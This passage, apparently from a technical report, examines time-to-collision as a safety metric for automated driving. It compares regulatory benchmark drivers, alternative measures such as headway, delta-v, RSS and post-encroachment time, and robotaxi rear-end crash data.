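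The two drivers behave very differently when an ego vehicle at 25 metres per second approaches a car that is moving into its lane at 15. The table shows the braking that each would choose at three gaps, if the ego vehicle had kept its speed until then and the reaction times were over:

| Gap (m) | TTC (s) | Threshold driver (m/s²) | Fuzzy driver (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7.0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
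| 18 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 5.0 |

The fuzzy driver starts to slow down at a TTC of about 8.5 seconds because it accounts for the possibility that the other car will brake to a halt, which TTC leaves out.

Before it brakes for a cut-in, the fuzzy driver also checks whether the paths will cross. It compares the time the other car needs to close the sideways gap with the time the ego vehicle needs to get completely past, plus 0.1 seconds. In the top row of the table, with cars 4.5 metres long, getting past takes 7.9 seconds. If the sideways gap is 1.7 metres, a drift of just over 0.2 metres per second is enough to make the driver brake. A car can easily drift that fast for a moment without leaving its lane.

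The choice of driver greatly changes how many crashes count as preventable. Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024), in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, simulated cut-ins over a grid of speeds, gaps and sideways speeds. They compared both drivers with a vehicle that follows the cut-in formula:

| Model | Crashes at 0–60 km/h | Crashes at 70–130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold driver | 25.5% | 26.9% |
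| Cut-in formula | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Fuzzy driver | 5.6% | 11.5% |

The grid gives rare and common cut-ins equal weight, so the results are not crash rates in traffic. But at low speeds, judging systems against the threshold driver would excuse more than four times as many crashes as judging them against the fuzzy driver, including some that the cut-in formula requires the system to avoid. Alms and colleagues conclude that even a simple lane-keeping system could outperform the regulation in some cases, and they could not tell whether its drafters intended this.

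### Comparing the model drivers with real ones

The regulation adopted both models without relying on tests against real emergencies. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, found only one earlier assessment, in which the fuzzy driver's developers used ordinary motorway traffic. They therefore tested both models on 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in everyday driving. In each near-crash, a slower car cut in abruptly and the volunteer avoided it by braking.

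The researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements, mostly from video. They then removed the volunteer's braking by holding the ego vehicle's speed constant from the moment its deceleration first reached 0.2 metres per second squared. Each model driver took over the ego vehicle in this altered version, while the other vehicle repeated its original movements. As a baseline, they also ran every encounter without any braking, which produced 24 crashes.

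The threshold driver braked in 34 of the 38 encounters and crashed in three of them. It braked later than the human in 27, and the median difference across the 34 was 0.5 seconds. It never braked in the other four, none of which ended in a crash. In three of those four, TTC was still above 2 seconds when the reaction time ended, and then rose because the other car accelerated. The fuzzy driver braked in all 38 encounters and never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28, with a median difference of 0.7 seconds, and in five it braked more than 2 seconds earlier. In one encounter, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

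According to Olleja and colleagues, the threshold driver is late because it detects a cut-in only from the other car's position, not its sideways speed, and because its reaction time is the same however urgent the situation is. All three crashes involved a high sideways speed.

The threshold driver brakes 1.15 seconds after the other car leaves its central zone, however fast that car is moving sideways. If the same 1.8-metre-wide car in a 3.5-metre lane moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second, it is 10 centimetres over the line when the driver brakes. At 2 metres per second, it is 1.8 metres over, so the whole car is already in the ego vehicle's lane. A person will usually react sooner to a car that swerves across than to one that drifts.

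In 63% of the near-crashes, the human driver began to brake while the other car was still entirely in its own lane. The cut-in formula in Regulation 157 uses the TTC measured later, when the other car's tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking. A system that waited until then could meet the cut-in requirement and still react later than most of these drivers.

The sample is small and not typical. Three of the 24 encounters that needed braking ended in a crash, which is 13%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The human drivers had no crashes because the researchers selected near-crashes and left out the few crashes in the data. They also excluded encounters in which the driver steered away or distraction contributed. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35. The original study found near-crashes largely by looking for hard braking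 or swerving, so it will have missed drivers who anticipated the cut-in and slowed gently.

Olleja and colleagues think that, on balance, their drivers were average or somewhat worse. If so, a competent and careful driver should have braked earlier than they did, which makes the threshold driver's late braking even harder to justify. It also partly justifies the fuzzy driver's early braking, though braking for a car two lanes away hardly seems competent.

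The disagreement is partly about what a model driver is for. The Joint Research Centre wanted one that would set "higher safety standards", and found that anticipation greatly reduces the number of unpreventable crashes. Olleja and colleagues want one that resembles a good human driver. They worry that the fuzzy driver may slow down for an early wobble and so avoid a later, sudden cut-in that no person could have avoided. An automated system would then fail for not matching it. A regulator may reasonably demand more than human performance, but it should say so rather than call the benchmark a human driver. The threshold driver is harder to defend for either purpose, since it crashed where ordinary people did not.

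### Limits for lane changes and parking

For lane changes by the automated vehicle itself, the 2021 EU draft used a fixed TTC to judge how hard other vehicles would have to brake. At the end of the lane change, a vehicle approaching from behind had to be at least 4 seconds away from a collision. Elli and Weast objected that the distance this requires depends only on the difference in speed. A car needs the same 4-metre gap whether it is travelling at 5 metres per second behind one at 4, or at 25 behind one at 24.

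They proposed a threshold that rises with speed, equal to the sum of the two speeds divided by twice the braking rate, plus a reaction time. With braking at 6 metres per second squared and no reaction time, the threshold is 4 seconds when both vehicles travel at about 24 metres per second, and 0.8 seconds when both travel at 5 metres per second. It shares a defect with the original: when the speeds are exactly equal, TTC is infinite, so the threshold requires no gap at all.

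Regulation 157 avoids the problem by limiting the other driver's deceleration. If the traffic law has no more specific rule, an ordinary lane change must not force an approaching vehicle to brake at more than 3 metres per second squared. In the more favourable of two cases, the calculation gives the other driver 0.4 seconds to react, counted from when the automated vehicle's tyre reaches the lane marking. The gap must also never fall below the distance the automated vehicle covers in one second:

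$$d = 0.4\,v_{\text{rel}}+\frac{v_{\text{rel}}^2}{2\times 3}+1.0\,v_{\text{ego}}$$

| Automated vehicle (km/h) | Approaching vehicle (km/h) | Gap for a TTC of 4 s (m) | Gap under Regulation 157 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 33.3 | 20.5 |
| 100 | 130 | 33.3 | 42.7 |

The closing speed is the same in both rows, so a TTC limit sets the same minimum gap for both. Regulation 157 requires a larger gap than in slow traffic when cars are at motorway speed, where the consequences could be worse if the car in front brakes.

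The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require physical tests as well as simulation. The cut-in tests must use a range of time-to-collision values, including some at which a collision is unavoidable, so testers can see whether the system still brakes sensibly in those cases. A separate test for needless braking requires that the vehicle not demand braking of more than 5 metres per second squared for an object it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

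The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) drops the idea of an excusable collision for automated valet parking. It requires these systems to avoid all collisions with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in the vehicle's path, at speeds of up to 30 km/h. The car must therefore drive slowly enough to stop for anything that might appear. With the braking and delay from the cut-in formula, a car at 30 km/h needs 8.7 metres to stop. If a pedestrian could step out from behind a pillar 3 metres ahead, the car can be going no faster than about 15 km/h at that point. A TTC limit would have excused a faster car, because braking could no longer prevent the collision by the time the pedestrian appeared.

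### Euro NCAP's ratings

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings, can stage collisions with soft targets and measure the result directly. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* defines TTC in the usual way, as the gap divided by the closing speed. In its 2026 programme, Euro NCAP calculates TTC for tests in which the car and the target travel in the same direction. Crossing and turning tests need a different time measure because the danger is where the two paths meet, and there is no gap along a shared lane to measure.

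Euro NCAP also calculates impact speed and the reduction in speed before impact. It awards points for emergency braking based on whether the car hit the target and, if it did, how much speed it had lost. TTC describes when the car reacted. That timing matters for judging a warning, but a car earns no points for it if the braking comes too late.

This is a sensible division, since the minimum TTC is zero in every collision, however mild. Take a car that approaches a stationary target at 50 km/h and brakes at 8 metres per second squared:

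| TTC when braking starts (s) | Impact speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 14 |
| 0.70 | 22 |
| 0.60 | 28 |

Braking less than a tenth of a second later turns a near miss into an impact at 14 km/h. Each further delay of the same length adds less to the impact speed, because the car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

### The American emergency braking rule

The US rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB), Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, is also based on the outcome. Under the version NHTSA issued in 2024, a new car or light truck passes a track test only if it does not touch the vehicle ahead, which may be stopped, moving slowly or braking. The tests go up to 50 mph with no help from the driver and up to 62 mph when the driver also brakes. On the road, the system must apply the brakes for an imminent collision with a lead vehicle at speeds of up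 to 90 mph. Other tests use pedestrian dummies, by day and at night.

The no-contact requirement in FMVSS 127 implies a minimum TTC at which each vehicle must respond, though the standard doesn't specify one. Assuming the braking rate and delay from Regulation 157, a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 50 mph would have to respond by the time TTC falls to 2.2 seconds. A car with stronger brakes could wait longer, and NHTSA leaves that choice to the manufacturer.

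A system that brakes far too readily could pass all these tests, so FMVSS 127 also includes two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in roads, which can produce a strong radar echo. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. That is about 2.5 metres per second squared, half the limit in the EU's test with passable objects. The two tests cover only a small part of the situations that can cause sensor errors.

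NHTSA gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The main American carmakers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, after arguing that available technology could not reliably meet the no-contact requirement at the speeds NHTSA chose.

### Regulation 185 and the safety case

A fixed limit suits a lane-keeping system because its surroundings vary little. The cut-in formula assumes a vehicle entering from the next lane at a constant speed, on a road without pedestrians. A driverless taxi in a city also encounters cyclists, delivery vans that stop in the lane and drivers who turn across its path, and no single TTC formula covers them all.

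UN Regulation 185, which the UN forum adopted in June 2026 for fully driverless systems, relies more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service than on fixed pass marks. A manufacturer can offer TTC results as evidence, but has to explain why the chosen threshold is right for the roads and speeds in question. If monitoring shows that the vehicles keep hitting things in encounters the safety case had classed as avoidable, either the threshold or the system is wrong.

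## Dangers that time-to-collision does not register

A time-to-collision (TTC) of 2 seconds may require light braking or an emergency stop, depending on the closing speed. TTC can also be infinite 1.5 seconds before a crash. Researchers have proposed other measures for most of what TTC leaves out, but these measures also have gaps.

### How hard the car must brake

An engineer can calculate required deceleration from the closing speed Δv and either the gap d or the TTC:

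$$a_{\text{req}}=\frac{\Delta v^2}{2d}=\frac{\Delta v}{2\,\mathrm{TTC}}$$

At the same TTC, required deceleration is therefore proportional to closing speed. The table shows three encounters with a TTC of 2 seconds. The descriptions come from a 1997 scale by Hupfer, which Westhofen reproduces:

| Closing speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Required deceleration (m/s²) | Hupfer's description |
|---|---|---|---|
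| 5 | 10 | 1.25 | Reaction |
| 20 | 40 | 5 | Heavy reaction |
| 30 | 60 | 7.5 | Emergency braking |

If the driver takes one second to react, the required deceleration doubles. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second it is still only 2.5 metres per second squared, but at 30 metres per second it is 15, more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

Required deceleration also ignores steering. For a driver with an empty lane alongside, TTC is the better guide to how difficult the escape is. *Acceleration-Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment in Automated Driving* (Wang, Popp and Winner, 2022) calculates the sideways acceleration needed to swerve past an obstacle. If neither vehicle is already moving sideways, this acceleration is twice the sideways distance divided by the square of TTC. Moving over by 1.8 metres, the width of a car, within 2 seconds takes 0.9 metres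 per second squared at any closing speed. The paper's metric uses whichever manoeuvre needs the least acceleration.

A required deceleration of 5 metres per second squared is manageable on a dry road, where ordinary tyres allow about 10, but not on packed snow, where they may allow 3. The brake threat number divides the required deceleration by the available one, so it is 0.5 on the dry road and 1.7 on the snow. At 1 or above, braking can no longer prevent the collision. The available deceleration is hard to estimate because tyre grip is difficult to measure until the car brakes hard. The crash potential index therefore treats available braking as a probability distribution and averages the chance that the required deceleration exceeds it. The index is only as accurate as that distribution, which depends on the road surface, the weather and the state of the brakes.

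### How hard the vehicles would hit

If nobody brakes in the three encounters above, all of them end in a collision after 2 seconds, but the consequences differ enormously. The usual measure of severity is delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact. When two vehicles travelling in the same direction collide and stay together, the ego vehicle's delta-v is

$$\Delta v_{\text{impact}}=\frac{m_{\text{other}}}{m_{\text{ego}}+m_{\text{other}}}\times \text{closing speed}$$

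where the m terms are the vehicles' masses. Two equally heavy cars each take half the closing speed. A rule that Joksch published in 1993 puts the chance of a death at roughly (delta-v / 31.74)⁴, with delta-v in metres per second. For equally heavy cars, that gives about 0.004% at a closing speed of 5 metres per second, 1% at 20 and 5% at 30. Cars have become safer since 1993, so these percentages are probably too high, but the steep rise with speed is the important part.

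Mass also changes the result. If a 1.5-tonne car runs into a 15-tonne lorry at a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car's delta-v is 18 metres per second and the lorry's is 1.8. Joksch's rule then gives the car's occupants a risk of about 11%, against 1% for a collision with another 1.5-tonne car at the same closing speed and TTC. Mullakkal Babu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on the highway*, found that none of the four conventional surrogate measures they examined, including inverse TTC, accounts for mass.

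Delta-v has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure how likely a crash is. If two equally heavy cars, each travelling at 25 metres per second on a country road, crashed head-on, each would have a delta-v of 25 metres per second, for which Joksch's rule gives a risk of 38%. Yet drivers routinely pass oncoming cars at these speeds without crashing. Westhofen therefore rates delta-v as highly valid for estimating injuries in collisions but hardly valid for near misses.

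A measure called conflict severity is meant to improve on this by subtracting the speed that emergency braking would remove, calculated as the deceleration multiplied by the TTC at the start of braking. Suppose a car is closing on a stationary one at 20 metres per second, with a TTC of 2 seconds, and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The formula subtracts 12 metres per second, which leaves an impact speed of 8. In fact the car would stop in time, because it needs a deceleration of only 5 metres per second squared. The formula is wrong because it counts only 2 seconds of braking, and a braking car takes longer than that to cover the gap.

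### Following too closely

Two cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 6 metres apart. Their speeds are equal, so TTC is infinite and required deceleration is zero. The lead vehicle then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the driver behind does the same one second later:

| Time since the lead vehicle braked (s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | TTC (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0 | infinite |
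| 0.25 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Once both cars are braking equally hard, the closing speed stays at 6 metres per second, and they collide 1.5 seconds after the lead vehicle began to brake. The following driver's braking barely delays the collision, which would otherwise have come after 1.4 seconds. To avoid the crash, this driver would have to brake at 12 metres per second squared from the moment they reach the brake, with 6 needed to match the lead vehicle's braking and 6 to remove the closing speed within 3 metres. The impact is mild, with a delta-v of 3 metres per second for equally heavy cars, but the cars are still travelling at 27 and 21 metres per second, and either driver could lose control.

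Time headway does reveal this danger, since a 6-metre gap at this speed is only 0.2 seconds. If both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the follower avoids a collision only if the headway is at least as long as the reaction time. This driver would therefore need a gap of at least 30 metres. An automated system that began full braking within 0.2 seconds could just avoid a collision with a 6-metre gap. In their track tests of emergency braking, Sultan and McDonald found that headway was the main factor in whether drivers could avoid a collision.

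Several countries regulate headway. Westhofen gives these figures:

| Country | Recommended headway (s) | Fines below (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Sweden | 3 | 1 |
| Austria | 2 | 0.4 |

Headway does not account for the speed of the vehicle ahead. A car travelling at 30 metres per second with a 60-metre gap has a headway of 2 seconds whether the lead vehicle is also travelling at 30 metres per second or has stopped. The driver doesn't need to brake if the speeds match, but must brake at 7.5 metres per second squared to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle.

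TTC and headway therefore flag different drivers. Mamdoohi, Fallah Zavareh and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative Analysis of Safety Performance Indicators Based on Inductive Loop Detector Data*, recorded 6,656 instances of one vehicle following another during a day in the slow lane of an Iranian motorway. Headway was below 2 seconds in 277 of them. Of these, TTC was below 1.5 seconds in only 17, and required deceleration exceeded 3.4 metres per second squared in only 13.

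In TTC's defence, Hayward designed it for vehicles already on a collision course, and two cars travelling at the same speed are not on one. Wang and colleagues say that headway shows potential danger, whereas TTC shows danger that has already arisen. They also point out that TTC can be low only if headway is low. This follows from the formulas, because the closing speed cannot exceed the ego vehicle's speed unless the other vehicle is coming towards it.

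The defence succeeds when the purpose is to count near misses. A researcher who counted every short headway on the Iranian motorway would have recorded hundreds of uneventful journeys along with a handful of close calls. The defence is less convincing when the purpose is to judge how somebody drives. The driver who follows at 6 metres has accepted the risk of a crash that only the driver in front can prevent, before TTC shows any danger. In this example, a warning set to a TTC of 4 seconds would sound about 1.3 seconds before the impact, far too late to help.

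The same omission affects software and product comparisons. *hia-gat* (2026), a model that predicts conflicts on motorways, learns rear-end danger from TTC labels, which cover only pairs of vehicles closing at more than 0.15 metres per second. Steady tailgating is therefore never labelled as a rear-end risk in its training data.

*Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared electric and combustion cars using adaptive cruise control. Among the ten cars of each type chosen for a comparison of spacing, the electric cars reached their free-flowing speed at a gap of 6 metres and the combustion cars at 15. Yet in the full data, TTC was below 1 second for 0.003% of the time in the electric cars and 0.023% in the combustion cars. Geffen and colleagues conclude that the electric cars were safer. The electric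 cars held a steadier speed, which is an advantage, but neither TTC nor required deceleration shows whether they could have stopped if the lead vehicle had braked hard. The paper also omits the 2 in the denominator of its formula for required deceleration. If its calculations follow the printed formula, its most critical threshold, given as 5 metres per second squared, is really 2.5.

### What the driver ahead might do

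TTC is calculated as if the other driver will keep the same speed. People following a car towards a traffic light that has just turned amber know that the car might brake, so they ease off the accelerator before its brake lights come on. A measure can account for this possibility by including what the other driver might reasonably do.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt, and is the set of formulas that Mobileye promotes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define the safe distance behind another vehicle as

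$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{brake,r}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{brake,f}}}\right]_+$$

The speeds of the rear and front vehicles are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. In the worst case, the rear vehicle accelerates at a_accel until it responds, then brakes at only a_brake,r, while the front vehicle brakes as hard as a_brake,f. The first three terms add up to the rear vehicle's stopping distance, and the last is the front vehicle's stopping distance. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The fuzzy driver in UN Regulation 157 compares stopping distances in much the same way.

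When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear vehicle has to start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a vehicle that always does this will never hit the one in front, provided the front vehicle never brakes harder than a_brake,f. Every rear-end crash must come after a moment when the gap first became unsafe, and under that condition, responding this way from that moment is always enough to prevent the crash.

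The result depends heavily on the assumptions. These are the safe distances when both cars travel at 30 metres per second and the response time is one second:

| Rear vehicle accelerates (m/s²) | Rear vehicle brakes (m/s²) | Front vehicle brakes (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) | Headway (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 49 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 103 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 4 | stops instantly | 159 | 5.3 |

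Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming very hard braking by the front vehicle makes the guarantee more dependable but makes the car too defensive for traffic to flow normally. They want regulators to choose the assumed values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

That choice is difficult on real roads. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that conditions are so varied and uncertain that it is hard to guarantee safety and still let the car drive freely. If the road in the 49-metre case might have an icy patch that halves the rear vehicle's braking to 3 metres per second squared, the safe distance becomes 124 metres. Other drivers would constantly move into the gap if the car kept this distance all winter, but its safety would no longer be guaranteed if it followed more closely.

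The safe distance also only classifies a gap as safe or unsafe. If it is 49 metres, gaps of 48 and 6 metres are both unsafe, although the first needs only a slight correction and the second is tailgating. The prescribed braking can be harsh, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, says that it may be undesirable for comfort and fuel use. On the Iranian motorway, Mamdoohi and colleagues applied an older index that compares stopping distances in the same way, with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds. It classed 19% of car-following events as unsafe, about sixty times as many as TTC did.

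Worst-case TTC assumes that both vehicles will do whatever brings them together soonest. If each can accelerate at 10 metres per second squared in any direction, two cars driving side by side 1.7 metres apart, as in ordinary motorway traffic, have a worst-case TTC of 0.4 seconds. Wang and colleagues consider the measure useful for discarding recordings in which no collision was possible, but too pessimistic for much else.

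### Paths that cross

A cyclist rides across a junction in front of a car travelling at 15 metres per second, and leaves the car's path half a second before the car gets there. If both keep their speed and course, they miss, so TTC is infinite throughout. Two-dimensional TTC is also infinite, because the outlines never overlap. But the car was only 7.5 metres away when the cyclist got clear, and could have hit the cyclist if their foot had slipped off the pedal.

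Post-encroachment time (PET) measures how narrow the escape was:

$$\mathrm{PET}=t_{\text{second enters}}-t_{\text{first leaves}}$$

The times refer to the area where the two paths cross, and the result here is 0.5 seconds. Westhofen lists 1 and 1.5 seconds as thresholds for a critical encounter, and more than 2 seconds as normal. PET uses what the road users actually did, so it does not need to assume constant speed and direction. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, describes that assumption as often violated in cities.

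PET can be high even when the driver had to brake hard to avoid a crash. If the car stops a metre short of the cyclist's path, and the driver waits until more than three seconds after the cyclist has passed to move on, PET is over 3 seconds and the encounter looks normal. PET also doesn't account for speed, so a car that passes half a second behind a cyclist gets the same value at 15 metres per second as at 3. And PET can't be used to decide when to brake, because it is available only once the encounter is over.

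Predictive versions of PET estimate when each road user will reach the crossing point. If the car is 2 seconds away and the cyclist 1.5, the predicted difference is 0.5 seconds. Ten seconds earlier, with the car 180 metres from the junction, the prediction would also have been 0.5 seconds, although much could still change. One variant therefore multiplies the difference by the sum of the two times, which gives 1.75 at the later moment and 11.75 at the earlier one. Only values below 3 raise an alarm, so the distant encounter no longer does. All of these versions rely on an assumption about future movement, usually constant speed, which PET avoids.

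### Road users out of sight

A car can calculate TTC only for something it has detected. Suppose it is passing a parked van when a child steps out 8 metres ahead. At 10 metres per second, TTC drops from infinity to 0.8 seconds, and the car would have to brake immediately at 6.3 metres per second squared to stop in time. At 7 metres per second, it would have to brake at 3.1 metres per second squared. Until the child appeared, TTC was infinite at both speeds, although the higher one was far more dangerous. Headway, required deceleration and delta-v have the same limitation, since they also need a known road user.

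Planners can allow for hidden road users by calculating every position that an unseen vehicle could reach and slowing the car enough to avoid them all. Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, argue that this often overestimates the risk because it ignores how traffic normally moves. Their planner uses simulated encounters to learn where hidden vehicles are likely to appear and cross the car's path, and slows the car before they come into view.

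They tested it on 100 recorded scenes in which another road user had been hidden from the car. The average minimum TTC was 3.6 seconds for a version of the planner that ignored hidden areas and 7.7 seconds for the full version. The time spent below a TTC of 3 seconds fell from about 1.6 seconds per eight-second scene to 0.5. TTC works here because the researchers calculated it afterwards, from recordings that included the hidden road users, information the car did not have when it chose its speed.

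The comparison with the more cautious approach is less clear. A planner using that approach had a worse minimum TTC, at 4.4 seconds, but less than half the risk on Jia and colleagues' own score, which multiplies the danger at each place by the car's speed there. They attribute this to the planner's low speeds. The planners controlled only the car's speed along a fixed path, so the test doesn't show whether a car could have done better by moving over to see past the obstruction.

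## Why a system with higher time-to-collision can be less safe

A car's time-to-collision (TTC) score usually covers only the road users ahead of it. Software that brakes more readily can therefore improve the score while endangering the people behind. The score can also rise because the car drives slowly or on easy roads, or because of how an analyst summarises the readings.

### Risk passed to the car behind

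Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second with an empty lane ahead, when its software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared. Another car is following 30 metres behind at the same speed. Its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard, so the car needs a headway of 1.5 seconds, or 45 metres, to avoid a collision. With only 30 metres, it hits the ego vehicle about four seconds after the false alarm, at a closing speed of 9 metres per second (32 km/h), even though the ego vehicle's forward TTC is infinite throughout.

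The follower shares the blame, because a one-second headway was too short for this driver. But the crash also depended on how hard the ego vehicle braked. The follower would have had to brake at 7.5 metres per second squared to avoid it, compared with only 2.1 if the ego vehicle had slowed at 2. An analyst can detect the danger by also calculating the following car's TTC, which had fallen to 2.6 seconds when its driver started to brake.

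A driving simulator experiment suggests that people find abrupt stops harder to follow. In *Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues (2020) had 24 people follow a car that imitated an automated vehicle by braking for stop signs at constant rates. The participants braked smoothly when the car slowed at 1 metre per second squared, but late when it slowed at 2.25 or more. Their average following distance was 25 metres, compared with 46 metres for another 24 people behind a car that replayed human driving. This difference is hard to interpret because the two lead cars also differed in speed and acceleration.

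The American emergency braking rule requires false-activation tests in only two situations, which leaves many false alarms to be discovered on the road. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, after three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard and another road user hit it from behind. Cruise recalled its cars in August 2024 to correct the braking, and NHTSA closed the case. In May 2024, NHTSA opened another investigation, into Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, after motorcyclists ran into the back of two test cars that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025. The recalls establish that the braking was a defect, but not how much it increased rear-end crashes.

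### How often other drivers run into automated vehicles

Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, compared automated cars being tested in California, mostly with a supervising driver, to more than 3,500 volunteers whom researchers had recorded in everyday driving. Between 2014 and early 2020, other vehicles rear-ended the test cars 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for the volunteers. Both figures include minor bumps.

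Part of the difference came from where the companies tested. The volunteers' rate was 6.6 in dense urban areas and 7.6 in business and industrial areas. Waymo, which tested mainly around suburban Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4, and its margin of error overlapped with the volunteers' margin for business and industrial areas. Cruise had a rate of 43.6 in downtown San Francisco, where traffic is probably denser than in most of the urban areas where the volunteers drove.

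Goodall concludes that when and where the test cars stopped mattered more than how hard they braked. While moving, the test cars did not have a significantly higher crash rate than the volunteers in urban or business areas. The excess came while they were stopped, at 8.9 crashes per million miles against 1.8 for the volunteers in business areas. The conclusion is plausible, but the data can't fully separate the effects of stopping and harsh braking, because a car that brakes sharply to a halt one second before the impact counts as stopped. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) found that deceleration raised the odds of a rear-end crash by 49% in autonomous mode, but deceleration includes ordinary braking, such as for a red light.

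In many of these crashes, the automated car did nothing unusual. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists 16 rear-end collisions, two of them simulated, and in 15 the other vehicle ran into the Waymo. In eight of the real collisions, the Waymo had stopped or was slowing gradually for a signal or for traffic.

More recent data cover cars with nobody at the wheel. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined 50 million driverless miles by Waymo between 2021 and 2024. They read the crash reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared these with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas and years, leaving out freeways. The table gives crashes per million miles for rear-end collisions between two vehicles:

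| Role in the collision | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

The two human rates are equal because every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Waymo's cars ran into others far less often than human drivers did. Other drivers probably ran into the Waymos less often too, so there is no sign of a greater risk to following traffic. But the rate at which Waymos were struck is based on only 13 crashes, and its uncertainty range just includes no difference. It also doesn't rule out needless braking by the Waymos, without which they might have been struck even less often.

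Abrupt braking can look like an improvement when a fleet is judged by how often it hits other vehicles from behind relative to how often they hit it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless vehicles from several operators. These vehicles ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. The method uses the number of times other drivers hit a fleet as a measure of how much traffic it meets. If abrupt braking doubled that number, the fleet would appear to hit others half as often, even if its actual rate stayed the same.

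Jang acknowledges this bias but sees no sign of it, because driverless vehicles in rear-end crashes were not unusually likely to be stationary. This check is weak because a car that is braking abruptly is still moving.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Two of the crashes may have followed false braking. In one, the Waymo had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. In the other, it had started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights for no stated reason. The accounts come from Waymo's own reports, so they may understate the company's role.

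### Slow traffic, stopped cars and red lights

A car driving at 15 metres per second on a motorway where everyone else drives at 30 never gains on the vehicle ahead, so its forward TTC is always infinite. But every driver who comes up behind closes on it at 15 metres per second. A parked car also has an infinite forward TTC, and zero jerk. These values don't measure whether the software could avoid a crash.

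Stopping can even cause a crash. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it in about two minutes. Then an SUV steered around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. No vehicle hit the Waymo, and the crash would not have lowered its forward TTC score.

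Ranjan and colleagues provide a systematic example from their simulated junction. They compared two versions of the model that steers the traffic. The newer version cut the number of vehicles that stopped in the middle of the junction from 47 to 1, and they describe such stops as incredibly dangerous. Yet the number of encounters with a TTC below 4 seconds hardly changed, from 1,041 to 1,047. For some turns, the TTC count even moved in the opposite direction to the driving:

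| Turn | Vehicles that ran a red light (older → newer) | Encounters below 4 s (older → newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, right | 0 → 69 | 89 → 57 |
| Eastbound, right | 49 → 0 | 37 → 139 |
| Eastbound, left | 37 → 0 | 55 → 139 |

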